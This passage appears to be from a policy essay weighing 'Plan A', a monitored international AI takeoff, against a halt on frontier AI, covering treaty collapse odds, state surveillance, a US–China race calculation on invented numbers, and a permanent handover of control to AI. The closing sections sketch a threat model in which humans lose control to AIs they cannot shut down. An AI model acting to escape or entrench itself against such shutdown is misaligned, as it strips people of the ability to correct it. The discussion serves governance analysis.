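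These results assume that governments can wait as long as they like. Suppose instead that the agreement has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, roughly the rate for past arms treaties, and that the race after a collapse would have a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction. With b at 0.1 per cent, the best wait then falls from 38 years to about 14. For people who care mainly about the long future, the durability of the agreement may therefore matter more than the danger of pandemics or nuclear war.

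The background risk also depends on the strategy. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons, run swarms of autonomous drones or destabilise politics. Plan A would keep such systems in use for years. They could also help with defence, and a small share of the scenario's wealth goes to that. A halt would avoid these dangers but leave the world with weaker tools against existing risks.

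### State control and the power of a race

Governments that can find and switch off every large computer could use that power for other purposes. Krier argues that state power has enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has. He objects that Plan A would put network taps in data centres and let governments shut down most training compute. He also says the plan's checks are designed to expose countries that break the deal, not officials who abuse it.

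*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to. It can also commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, or block a model with export controls. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments could see what American officials see. A commenter replied that such interventions now use up a president's political capital and might fail in court. One author conceded that Plan A would involve governments more, which is a drawback for anyone who expects them to handle that role badly. Transparency, like the safeguards in the MIRI draft, would be much less useful in China.

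The stronger reply is that an unrestrained race would concentrate power more, an argument Scher and colleagues also make in defence of their halt. Kokotajlo points out that a president cannot easily use nuclear weapons to win a struggle at home, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective for that. He sees a very real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy.

It remains unclear which form of restraint is safer. Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power applies especially to restraint that includes joint safety research and approval of new systems. A halt would not need such approvals at first, and it would not give an ambitious government stronger AI to use against its own people. However, a strict ban on research would require closer surveillance of scientists. Plan A would leave researchers freer, but expert-level AI could replace the soldiers, police and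 officials whose refusal to cooperate can restrain a ruler.

The hope is to prevent this by spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries. But if only 8 per cent of Americans had jobs, few people could put pressure on the government by striking, and most would rely on a dividend that politicians controlled. A halt would probably let workers keep that leverage for longer.

Bostrom is particularly wary of a national pause that exempts the armed forces, because it could move AI work into secret military projects and make a coup easier. An international ban without exemptions might avoid that danger, but he fears that tight enforcement could eventually lead to worldwide totalitarianism.

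### Who decides and who gets there first

The American and Chinese governments would have the most influence under either strategy. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a veto so that the council can change the rules quickly. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked on it, and there would be no worldwide regulator. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while their countries spied on each other. People elsewhere would have little say over either arrangement, though more than over a race between a few companies.

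Under either strategy, the United States would give up the chance to use its lead to reach superintelligence first. Under a halt, it could at least keep selling its existing models without rivals overtaking them, whereas Plan A would let rivals catch up.

How much that sacrifice matters depends partly on alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. Suppose a race gives a 50 per cent chance of alignment and an 85 per cent chance that the United States wins, while joint restraint gives an 80 per cent chance of alignment and makes either country equally likely to finish first. If an aligned American superintelligence is worth 1, an aligned Chinese one v and a misaligned one 0, the race is worth 0.425 + 0.075v and restraint 0.4 + 0.4v. On these invented numbers, an American should prefer the race only if v is below about 0.08, meaning that a Chinese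 victory would be almost as bad as extinction. Some Americans do take that view, and thezvi cites a critic who thinks Plan A gives it too little weight.

The calculation treats each country as a single owner. For an American citizen, it may matter just as much whether a president or chief executive could control the superintelligence alone.

### A handover nobody could reverse

Even if a controlled takeoff prevents extinction, humans may permanently lose control. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* called a handover to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and preferred Plan S. This objection applies even if the AIs are aligned and look after people well, because later generations could not take back the decision.

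Defenders of Plan A can reply that the handover has no deadline, and that governments could even keep AI at expert level permanently if the agreement lasted. But people might lose much of their practical control before any formal handover. Kokotajlo imagines AIs that outnumber humans and think 100 times as fast, with people relying on AI assistants to keep up. Voters and officials could still approve decisions but might not be able to judge them independently.

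A halt would preserve human control while it lasted, but only a permanent ban would avoid the choice. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent without anybody planning it. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, waiting a few more decades will suit them. By the time they are old, their successors may have the same reason to delay. He thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if one country or an international body controls the timing, which could happen under either strategy.

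A later generation could lift a ban that had lasted too long, but it could not take back control from AIs that humans were unable to shut down. This favours waiting if future generations count, though being able to lift the ban later would not help people who died before then.
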